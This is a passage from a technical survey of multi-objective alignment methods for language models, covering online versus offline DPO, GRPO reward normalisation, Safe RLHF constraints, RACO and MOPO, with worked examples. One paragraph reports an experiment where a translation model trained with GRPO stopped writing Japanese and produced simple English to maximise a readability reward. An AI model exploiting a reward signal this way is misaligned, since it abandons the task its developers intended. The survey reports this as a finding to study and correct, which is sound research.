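MODPO's labels and margins all concern responses that existed before training began. As training changes the model, it starts to write different responses, and the loss contains no direct information about them. Advocates of online training consider this a bigger problem than the difficulty of reinforcement learning. Online methods include MORLHF and MO-ODPO, which Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. MO-ODPO scores the model's new responses with reward models, turns them into preference pairs and trains on them with the DPO loss.

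### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C, so the dataset compares only A with B, and annotators like the two equally. The DPO loss depends only on how training has changed the odds between A and B, so it is lowest when they stay equally likely. A model that writes A and B half the time each reaches this minimum, but so does one that writes each of them 5% of the time and C 90% of the time.

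Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem based on this observation in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that DPO's implicit rewards are nearly correct in absolute terms on the reference model's responses, which is more than its loss can guarantee. Even then, small errors can shift probability to C. If the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.01 too low and $\beta$ is 0.1, each loses about a tenth of its probability, which goes to C. If the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity, however small the error on A and B.

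Song and colleagues describe such gaps through coverage, the largest factor by which a model raises any response's probability above the reference model's:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

Global coverage requires one constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ to satisfy this for every model that training might produce, while local coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{KL}}$ to satisfy it only for models within a given KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, DPO falls short of the best penalised objective by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and RLHF by at most order $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be far smaller.

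RLHF needs only local coverage, partly because it computes the KL penalty on the model's own responses. If the model starts to write C, the next batch of samples contains C and the penalty for it is large. RLHF also needs a bounded reward model, which developers usually ensure by clipping or normalising its scores. With scores between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the RLHF optimum is at most $2R/\beta$. Without a bound, the reward model could give C an enormous score, and RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO.

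The theorem ranks the two guarantees but does not show that RLHF produces a good model. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound on the divergence is 20, and Song and colleagues point out that a model within such a bound can still raise some probabilities by an exponentially large factor. RLHF also learns its reward model from the same fixed pairs, so a reward model that overrates C within its bounds will still train the language model to favour C. The analysis does not cover methods that label new responses during training, such as MO-ODPO.

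DPO can also do better than its worst case because neural networks generalise. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, a response's log-probability is a linear function of two features, B lies halfway between A and C, and the reference model generates each a third of the time. Suppose comparisons of A with B lead DPO to make B $e$ times as likely as A. The linear form then makes C $e$ times as likely as B, so the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the dataset have become less likely, which is the right outcome if C is the best response. That depends on whether people's preferences follow the same pattern as the model's features, which can't be checked with the offline data alone.

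Song and colleagues built hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to test the value of new samples separately from the value of a reward model. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the model's own unlabelled responses. On TL;DR summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49, averaged over three random seeds. PPO had an even higher win rate in an earlier study with a similar set-up, which suggests that scoring the new samples also helps, though the methods differ in other ways too.

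This argument concerns a single objective, but it also applies to MODPO. A margin reward model could score response C, but MODPO applies it only to responses in the dataset. The problem may be more serious with several objectives. If a dataset's only responses to dangerous questions are full instructions or flat refusals, it contains no response that is both safe and useful, such as one that declines to explain methamphetamine synthesis but describes treatment for addiction. An online method can sample such a response and, because it scores well on both objectives, make it more likely.

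### Reinforcement learning on several rewards

In MORLHF, the update to the model depends on each response's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. Implementations differ in how they calculate the expectation and in when they combine the objectives. The PPO version in *Which Preferences to Train On?* estimates a separate advantage for each objective and takes their weighted sum. Gupta and colleagues use REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, for the reinforcement-learning baselines in their experiments.

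Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with each other. With several rewards, developers have usually added them up first and then normalised the total:

$$A_j = \frac{s_j - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}, \qquad s_j = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,j},$$

where $r_{k,j}$ is the reward of response $j$ on objective $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

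This makes the effect of the weights depend on the scale of the rewards. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards in a large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If a developer gives equal weight to two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second.

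In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. Under GRPO, the model eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English instead. One such output scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

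Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

Ichihara and colleagues use equal weights. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales. The win rate in the translation test rose to 68.8%. Two other base models also did better with MO-GRPO than with GRPO, although neither had lost to its untrained version after GRPO training. *Two is better than one* (2026) confirms the scale problem with quite different rewards, which measure a model's agreement with itself and its confidence. Adding them before normalising lowered accuracy, and the confidence reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward.

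Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA reach nearly the same formula in *GDPO*, but to solve a different problem. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards of equal weight. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the other response passes both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which changes the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41. It then normalises the advantages again across the whole training batch, so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards.

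Liu and colleagues tested GDPO against GRPO on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit. Across three models and five benchmarks, the models trained with GDPO broke the limit less often in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten and less accurate in four. But a program computed both rewards with simple checks, so the results may not carry over to learned scores for helpfulness or harmlessness.

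Separate normalisation changes the objective, which matters for any comparison with MODPO. Suppose two responses score 2 and 0 on helpfulness, and 0 and 0.1 on harmlessness. At equal weights, their weighted rewards are 1 and 0.05, so the more helpful response is clearly better. After separate normalisation, the large gap in helpfulness and the tiny gap in harmlessness become equal in size and opposite in sign. Both responses get an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. In effect, the weights vary from prompt to prompt, and the method no longer maximises the weighted sum that MODPO and plain MORLHF share.

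*BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, includes a proof that GRPO cannot distinguish responses whose individual rewards differ but add up to the same weighted sum. Under linear scalarisation such responses are equally good, so this is a flaw only for someone who doubts that the weighted sum is the right measure of quality.

Separate normalisation can also lose distinctions between responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on one objective and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. This is true for each objective alone, but at equal weights the two sets of advantages cancel exactly. *GD²PO* (2026) objects more generally that GDPO still reduces the objectives to a single number, which makes training vulnerable when they conflict.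 *GPDPO* (2026) instead uses Pareto dominance within the group.

Rewards can differ in difficulty as well as in scale. In the maths experiments, models learned within about 100 training steps to keep their answers short, and their accuracy fell at first. Halving the weight on length changed the rate of overlong answers to AIME competition problems by at most about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

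### Constraints instead of fixed weights: Safe RLHF

A developer may find it easier to state how much harm is acceptable than to choose a weight for harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) lets the developer set such a limit, using a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model learns from comparisons of which response is safer and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. The labels set the zero point of $c$, with unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below.

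The language model then has to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d.$$

To solve this with PPO, Safe RLHF replaces the limit with a penalty, $\lambda(c-d)$, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also process images, gives the update as

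$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\, J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Training estimates this amount from a moving average of recent scores. While the model is too harmful, $\lambda$ grows and harm counts for more; once the model is within the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks again.

Safe RLHF also divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$, so the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The weights are equal at $\lambda=1$, and are 0.2 and 0.8 at $\lambda=4$. At any moment, Safe RLHF is therefore training on an ordinary weighted sum. Unlike MORLHF, it adjusts the weights based on the model's measured behaviour, which requires a steady supply of the model's current responses.

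Ji and colleagues used this method on Alpaca-7B and found that the costs of its responses to provocative prompts fell. However, a limit on the average cost allows rare but serious failures. With a limit of 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 8. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

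Constraints do not strictly require reinforcement learning. The same paper mentions SafeDPO, which uses supervised learning for the constrained problem. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also tries to add constraints to DPO.

### MO-ODPO step by step

MO-ODPO keeps the new samples and the reward models of MORLHF but replaces the reinforcement-learning update with the DPO loss. It trains a single conditioned model for all weight vectors. For each prompt, a training step runs as follows:

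1. Sample a weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls the spread. Values below 1 favour extreme weights, 1 makes all weight vectors equally likely, and values above 1 favour balanced weights. Gupta and colleagues round the weights to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights in front of the prompt as a short instruction, such as "Helpfulness: 0.3, Harmlessness: 0.7".
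3. Sample two responses from the current model.
4. Score both responses with every reward model. The reward models see only the original prompt, without the weights.
5. Compute each response's weighted score and label the higher one as the winner.
6. Apply the DPO loss to this pair, with the weights still in the prompt, and update the model.

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.6. The label depends on the weights in the prompt:

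| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.54 | B |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.52 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.44 | A |

The label flips at a helpfulness weight of 4/9. Because the same pair can have opposite labels under different weights, the model can lower the loss only by conditioning on the instruction.

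Gupta and colleagues point out that preference data for different objectives usually come from separate datasets, so few pairs have labels for every objective. MO-ODPO also solves this problem, because it needs only one reward model per objective, each trained on its own dataset, and these models can score any new response.

However, the label discards the size of the reward difference. A wins by 0.05 at equal weights and by 0.32 at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, but the DPO loss treats the two cases identically. The labels also contain no noise, like those in Zhou and colleagues' synthetic test, so the loss has no finite optimum, and how far the model moves depends on $\beta$ and the length of training. MO-ODPO therefore does not have the same optimum as MORLHF and MODPO, even though it uses the same weighted rewards. A developer could restore their optimum by choosing the winner at random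 with the Bradley-Terry probability. B would then win about 53% of the time at weights of (0.3, 0.7), where its lead is 0.13.

MO-ODPO produced better trade-offs than most of the methods Gupta and colleagues compared it with. But none of those methods trained only on a fixed preference dataset, as MODPO does. The closest comparison, a conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning, also used new samples. The results therefore support the DPO loss as an alternative to REINFORCE, but they do not show how much online training adds.

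### Exploration and the choice of training weights

A conditioned model learns only from the responses it samples. If it writes similar responses under different weights, it learns little about how the weights should change its behaviour. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found this problem in MO-ODPO and addressed it in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in this case how well a reader could infer the weights from the response.

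Their method, MI-EPO, adds a second loss to the online DPO loss. After sampling a response $y$ under weights $w^+$, it draws another weight vector $w^-$ at random and compares how strongly the model favours the response under each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{YW} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_w\,\rho(y,w^+) - \beta_w\,\rho(y,w^-)\big), \qquad \rho(y,w)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,w)}.$$

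The term for $w^+$ stays fixed during the update, so the loss can fall only if the response becomes less likely under $w^-$. This prevents the model from reinforcing whatever it has just written.

This loss uses no reward scores, so it encourages responses to different weights to differ without specifying how. A model could satisfy it by opening each response with a phrase specific to the weights. The DPO part of the training objective has to ensure that the responses differ in helpfulness and harmlessness. The loss also ignores how close the two weight vectors are, so it separates responses for nearly identical weights as strongly as responses for opposite ones.

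Xie and colleagues report a large gain over MO-ODPO with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness. Hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a front dominates, rose from 1.54 to 2.70, and the spread of scores under the same weights fell from 0.62 to 0.29. The gains were much smaller with Qwen3-8B on a different dataset, where hypervolume rose from 1.68 to 1.98 and the spread fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

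It is not clear that the MI-EPO paper compared its method with Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, MO-ODPO. The paper states that MI-EPO without its second loss is equivalent to MO-ODPO, but removing that loss leaves an online form of DPO loss weighting. For responses A and B, with weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, the optimum under loss weighting is a 70% preference for B. That figure depends only on the weights, so it would be the same if B were only slightly more harmless. The preferred response changes at a helpfulness weight of 0.5 under loss weighting and 4/9 under MO-ODPO, so the two algorithms favour different responses between those values.

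*Which Preferences to Train On?* concerns the weights themselves. MO-ODPO samples them from the same distribution throughout training, although some trade-offs may be harder to learn than others. The paper's method, MAESTRO, shifts the distribution towards the weights on which the model currently scores worst. Each objective $i$ has its own Dirichlet parameter $\alpha_i$, which starts at 1. Before each PPO update, MAESTRO samples a small batch of weight vectors and responses, eight by default. From these it estimates $\hat g_i$, the change in the average weighted score that would follow from increasing $\alpha_i$, and then sets

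$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\,\exp(-\eta\,\hat g_i),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If more weight on harmlessness would lower the average score, the parameter for harmlessness grows, and the model practises harmlessness-heavy weights more often. For this calculation, MAESTRO replaces raw rewards with a smoothed version of their rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers does not dominate. It then trains the language model by PPO on weight vectors from the new distribution.

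With LLaMA-2-7B, this gave better trade-offs than any of three fixed Dirichlet distributions. The advantage was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness but substantial for humour and helpfulness. The best fixed distribution for the first pair of objectives was the worst for the second, which is a good argument against choosing one in advance. The comparison did not include MO-ODPO.

A model can score low at some weights even when more practice would not help. In the earlier example, the two models on the front have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of 8 and 3 for one and 6 and 7 for the other. The best attainable weighted score is 8 if only helpfulness counts, 7 if only harmlessness counts, and 6.5 at equal weights. A model that already does as well as possible at every weighting would still score lowest at intermediate weights, and MAESTRO could spend its training there for no benefit.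 A better target would be the gap between the current score and the best attainable one, but nobody knows the best attainable score in advance.

### The offline side's reply

Defenders of offline training answer that online methods bring back most of what DPO removed. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* argues that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computing time because it trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model. MO-ODPO has no critic, but it needs a reward model for every objective and generates text throughout training. With two objectives, one pass over 10,000 prompts requires 20,000 responses and 40,000 scores. With 10,000 existing pairs, MODPO needs 20,000 margin scores and no new text, and it can store the scores and reuse them for every weight vector. However, a single run of MO-ODPO covers all the weight vectors, while MODPO needs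 a run for each.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* adds that explicit reward models distort the preferences users specify. The experiments with GRPO support this, since the scale of a reward can matter more than the weight a developer gives it. But the objection also applies to MODPO, whose margin comes from reward models.

The new samples also add no new human judgements. In MORLHF and MO-ODPO, reward models trained on a fixed set of preference pairs score the samples, so online training can reinforce the reward models' mistakes on unfamiliar responses. Offline training relies on the language model to generalise to such responses. Online training is therefore better only if the reward models score unfamiliar responses more reliably than the language model generalises to them, or if people label some of the new responses during training.

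HyPO is a compromise because it adds a KL penalty that needs samples from the model but no scores for them. MODPO could use the same penalty. It would discourage the model from moving towards responses that the reference model rarely produces, but it would not show which unfamiliar responses are good.

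## The case against a plain weighted sum

MODPO, MORLHF and MO-ODPO get their training text from different sources, but all three combine several objectives into one by adding up rewards with fixed weights. DPO loss weighting does the same with losses. Critics consider this step, called linear scalarisation, the weak point for two reasons. During training, an update that improves the weighted total can make one objective worse even when another update would improve them all. Some good trade-offs may also be unreachable with any choice of weights. RACO addresses the first objection, and MOPO replaces most of the weights with minimum levels.

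### Gradient conflict

The gradient of a loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each training update moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. With several objectives, each loss has its own gradient. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step against one gradient then lowers that loss but raises the other.

Suppose a model has just two parameters, and the gradients are $(1, 0)$ for the helpfulness loss and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ for the harmlessness loss. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted gradient is

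$$g_0 = 0.8\,(1,\,0) + 0.2\,(-0.8,\,0.6) = (0.64,\,0.12).$$

A small step of size $\eta$ against a direction $d$ lowers a loss with gradient $g$ by about $\eta\, g\cdot d$. A step against $g_0$ therefore lowers the helpfulness loss by $0.64\eta$. The dot product for harmlessness is $-0.512 + 0.072 = -0.44$, so the harmlessness loss rises by $0.44\eta$.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks, looks for a better direction close to the weighted gradient. Among all directions within a distance $c\lVert g_0\rVert$ of $g_0$, it picks the one that gives the worst-off objective the largest improvement. The constant $c$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $c = 0.8$, the allowed distance in the example is $0.8\times 0.65 = 0.52$, and the best choice is to go that far along the harmlessness gradient:

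$$(0.64,\,0.12) + 0.52\,(-0.8,\,0.6) \approx (0.22,\,0.43).$$

Both losses now fall. The figures below are the reductions per unit of step size.

| Update direction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient (0.64, 0.12) | 0.64 | −0.44 | 0.42 |
| Corrected, $c=0.4$ (0.43, 0.28) | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| Corrected, $c=0.8$ (0.22, 0.43) | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

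With $c = 0.8$, the correction slows the improvement in helpfulness to about a third of its previous rate, although the developer gave helpfulness four times the weight of harmlessness. A smaller correction may be too weak. With $c = 0.4$, harmlessness still gets worse, though more slowly.

### How RACO works

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* applies CAGrad to preference training in a method called RACO. It needs preference labels for every objective but no reward models. Each training step runs as follows:

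1. Take a batch of preference pairs and compute a separate DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, with its gradient $g_i$, for each objective.
2. Add the gradients using the developer's weights: $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
3. Find the correction weights $p$, non-negative numbers that sum to one, which minimise $G_p\cdot g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert G_p\rVert$, where $G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$. This gives the CAGrad direction and has a closed-form solution for two objectives.
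4. Clip each correction weight so that it does not exceed the developer's weight: $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
5. Add the clipped correction to the weighted gradient and take a step against the result:

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde G_p}{\lVert \tilde G_p\rVert}, \qquad \tilde G_p = \sum_i \tilde p_i\, g_i .$$

Without the clipping in step 4, the method is CAGrad with the developer's weights in place of equal ones. RACO adds the clipping because CAGrad protects whichever objective is doing worst, and that is often the one the developer cares about least. In a model with billions of parameters trained on noisy labels, CAGrad's correction can then override the balance the developer intended.

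Clipping does not change the update in the example above. The correction weights are 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Clipping reduces the 1 to 0.2, but the correction still points along the harmlessness gradient, and step 5 restores its length. With two objectives, clipping changes the update only if the correction weights are both above zero and differ from the developer's weights, and the two gradients do not lie on one line.

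These conditions hold for the same gradients if the developer's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The correction weights are then 0.36 and 0.64, and clipping lowers the 0.64 to 0.4. With $c=0.8$, the reductions per unit of step size are:

| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Corrected, without clipping | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
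| Corrected and clipped | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Without clipping, both objectives improve equally despite the developer's preference for helpfulness. With clipping, helpfulness improves several times as fast. The weighted total also falls faster, partly because the clipped update is longer than the other two.

RACO's developers prove that with two objectives, clipping always turns the correction towards the plain weighted gradient if it changes the update at all. They present this as an acceleration because it increases the guaranteed reduction in the weighted loss per step. But DPO loss weighting minimises the same loss, so clipping brings RACO closer to the method it is meant to improve on. Clipping can also remove the protection for a low-weight objective, which was the reason for the correction.

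The paper's toy problem has two prompts, each with two responses that the objectives rank in opposite orders, and gives the objectives weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The loss for the low-weight objective starts at 1.41. After one step, it rises to 1.47 with the plain weighted gradient and 1.51 with clipped CAGrad, but falls to 1.39 with unclipped CAGrad.

### What the convergence theorem promises

The central theorem about RACO concerns the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i$. If the losses are smooth and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, then after $T$ steps

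$$\min_{t<T}\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}.$$

The gradient of the weighted loss thus shrinks towards zero. Any point RACO converges to is also Pareto critical, meaning that, to first order, no small change to the parameters improves every loss at once. A larger $c$ weakens the bound. At $c = 0.8$, the right-hand side is 2.8 times as large as without a correction.

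The guarantee is modest because a Pareto-critical point is not necessarily on the Pareto front; a distant set of parameters may be better on every objective. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* acknowledges this and two further gaps. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training uses small random batches. The theorem also does not establish how many preference pairs are enough, or whether a front measured on the training data matches the true one.

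More importantly, RACO and DPO loss weighting both stop only where the gradient of a weighted sum is zero. A large network has many such points, so the two methods can still produce different models, and the models can differ even more if training stops early.

In the toy problem, RACO's apparent advantage comes from stopping early. The problem has a single optimum, where the low-weight objective has a loss of about 3.0. After 100 steps, that loss is 2.87 with the plain weighted gradient and 2.19 with RACO, because RACO has moved less of the way to the optimum. A developer who prefers the balance at 2.19 could also get it by choosing less extreme weights.

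Like loss weighting, RACO does not give the same result as optimising the weighted reward. In the earlier example of a more helpful but more harmful response, a sufficiently flexible model trained with RACO would approach a log-ratio difference of −3 instead of −5.

### Tests of RACO on summaries

The RACO paper trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TL;DR summary pairs for quality and conciseness. Human labels determined which summary in each pair was better on quality, and the shorter one counted as better on conciseness. The two objectives favoured different summaries in 60% of the pairs.

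*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* compares its method, RACO, with DPO loss weighting and AMoPO (2025). AMoPO also trains offline on a preference loss for each objective and needs neither reward models nor a reference model. It adapts the loss weights during training but, as the RACO paper points out, still minimises a weighted combination of the losses.

The main measure was a margin, the average of $\sigma(\log\pi(y^+)-\log\pi(y^-))$ over 2,000 held-out pairs for each objective. It is high when the model gives the preferred summary a much higher probability than the rejected one. With a weight of 0.8 or 0.2 on quality, AMoPO and loss weighting generally improved the objective with more weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the outermost front across five weight vectors and both models.

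When the objectives disagree about a pair, its two margins always add up to 1, because any probability that moves towards the better summary moves away from the shorter one. No method can raise both margins on such a pair. A rise in both averages has to come from the other 40% of pairs, where the shorter summary is also the better one, so RACO must have learned more from these pairs. A plausible explanation is that loss weighting, with most of the weight on quality, learns from the conflicting pairs that longer summaries are better and then misjudges pairs where the shorter one is better.

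The margin doesn't measure the summaries a model writes itself, so RACO's developers ran a second test. Two existing scoring models rated summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness to the original post. RACO again had the better front with both language models, and its advantage was largest at weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

Removing the clipping made the quality and conciseness results clearly worse at these extreme weights and had less effect near equal weights, so clipping seems to help in practice, even though it weakens the protection in the toy problem. The developers also had to tune the size of the correction, using $c=0.4$ for the Qwen and Llama instruction models, 0.7 for the Gemma instruction model and 0.8 for the two base models. For Qwen, values between 0.35 and 0.45 gave similar results.

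### Tests of RACO on BeaverTails

To test RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness, its developers trained four models with about 4 billion parameters each: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. RACO achieved a better overall trade-off than AMoPO and loss weighting, as measured by the scoring models published with BeaverTails.

GPT-5.1 also compared responses directly, with instructions to consider both qualities but to put harmlessness first. The table covers both baselines and helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

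| Model | RACO's win rates | Comparisons below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51% to 79% | None |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43% to 64% | 2 of 6 |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | 46% to 64% | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | Up to 77% | None |

All six losses occurred at helpfulness weights of 0.2 or 0.5. RACO's developers attribute them to the judge's instructions, which favoured harmlessness, whereas RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness at high harmlessness weights. That explanation is fair at equal weights. But a harmlessness weight of 0.8 sets much the same priority as the judge's instructions, so a method that trades harmlessness away at that setting is not following the weights very well.

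The differences are also uncertain. The reported percentages all match whole numbers out of 166, up to rounding, which suggests about 166 judgements per comparison. With that many independent judgements, a win rate has to reach roughly 58% to rule out a tie at the usual 95% level. RACO reaches that rate in about half of its comparisons, and none of its losses is large enough to rule out a tie.

The most serious gap is that RACO was not compared with MODPO itself. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* describes loss weighting as a MODPO baseline, but the two methods have different optima, and Zhou and colleagues had already found MODPO better than loss weighting in their synthetic test. The paper's reasons for leaving MODPO out are weak. It says MODPO does not accept user weights and needs separate reward models for different weights, but the weight vector is part of the MODPO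 loss, and the same margin reward models serve every weight vector. The tests also did not include MORLHF or report how far each model had moved from its reference model. They support the claim that conflict-averse updates improve on adding DPO losses, but they do not show that RACO beats adding rewards.

### Leaving out the conflicting pairs

Developers can also avoid conflicts between objectives by choosing the training data. The simplest way is to keep only the pairs in which the same response is preferred on every objective, then run ordinary DPO on them without weights.

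The rule removes the examples from which a model could learn how to balance the objectives. On the TL;DR pairs above, it would discard 60% of the data. If the only harmless responses to dangerous questions are refusals and annotators find refusals unhelpful, the rule could remove almost all the dangerous questions. The developer also cannot choose a different balance.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) used this rule as a baseline in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.31 on helpfulness and 0.30 on harmlessness, close to the 0.32 and 0.33 they report for MODPO but far below their own method's 0.48 and 0.46. With Zephyr-7B, it nearly matched their MODPO baseline on helpfulness and beat it on harmlessness. More selective rules might keep some of the conflicting pairs, but any rule has to keep enough of them for the model to learn how to balance the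 objectives.

### Minimum levels instead of weights: MOPO

A helpfulness weight of 0.6 is hard to interpret in practice. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore let the developer choose one primary objective and set a minimum level for each of the others. Their method, MOPO, works offline with preference labels alone. Its minimum levels resemble Safe RLHF's limit on harm, but MOPO has no reward or cost model and does not sample responses during normal training steps.

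MOPO measures success by win rates. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a randomly drawn alternative on the primary objective, and $q_k(y)$ the same probability for another objective $k$. The goal is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[p(y)] - \tau\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[q_k(y)] \ge b_k ,$$

where $b_k$ is the floor for objective $k$ and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. To solve it, Agnihotri and colleagues introduce a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ for each floor. For fixed multipliers, the best model is

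$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[p(y)+\sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)\Big]\Big).$$

Each multiplier rises and falls during training much as the one in Safe RLHF does.

The expression in square brackets is a weighted sum. MOPO does not abolish the weights but finds them automatically. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often. The first wins 70% of direct comparisons on helpfulness but only 10% on harmlessness. If alternatives come equally from both responses, and a response ties with itself, the first response has average win rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and the second has 0.4 and 0.7. With helpfulness as the primary objective and $\tau = 0.1$, the solutions are:

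| Floor on harmlessness | Multiplier | Share of the more helpful response | Helpfulness win rate | Equivalent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% | 0.58 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.56 and 0.44 |

A developer who knew the equivalent weights could reach the same models without a floor, after adjusting the KL penalty. But those weights depend on the data and the reference model, and nobody knows them in advance. If the reference model were safer, the same floor would need a smaller multiplier, while a fixed weight would keep pushing towards harmlessness.

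MOPO uses win rates, so, like loss weighting, it treats a clearly harmful response and a catastrophically harmful one almost the same.

In a language model, the formula above still requires a sum over all possible responses. MOPO avoids this by imitation. It computes $\rho(y)$, the factor by which the ideal model should raise each dataset response's probability above the reference model's, and trains the language model to reproduce the responses with $\rho(y)$ as their weights:

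$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(y)\log\pi(y)\big].$$

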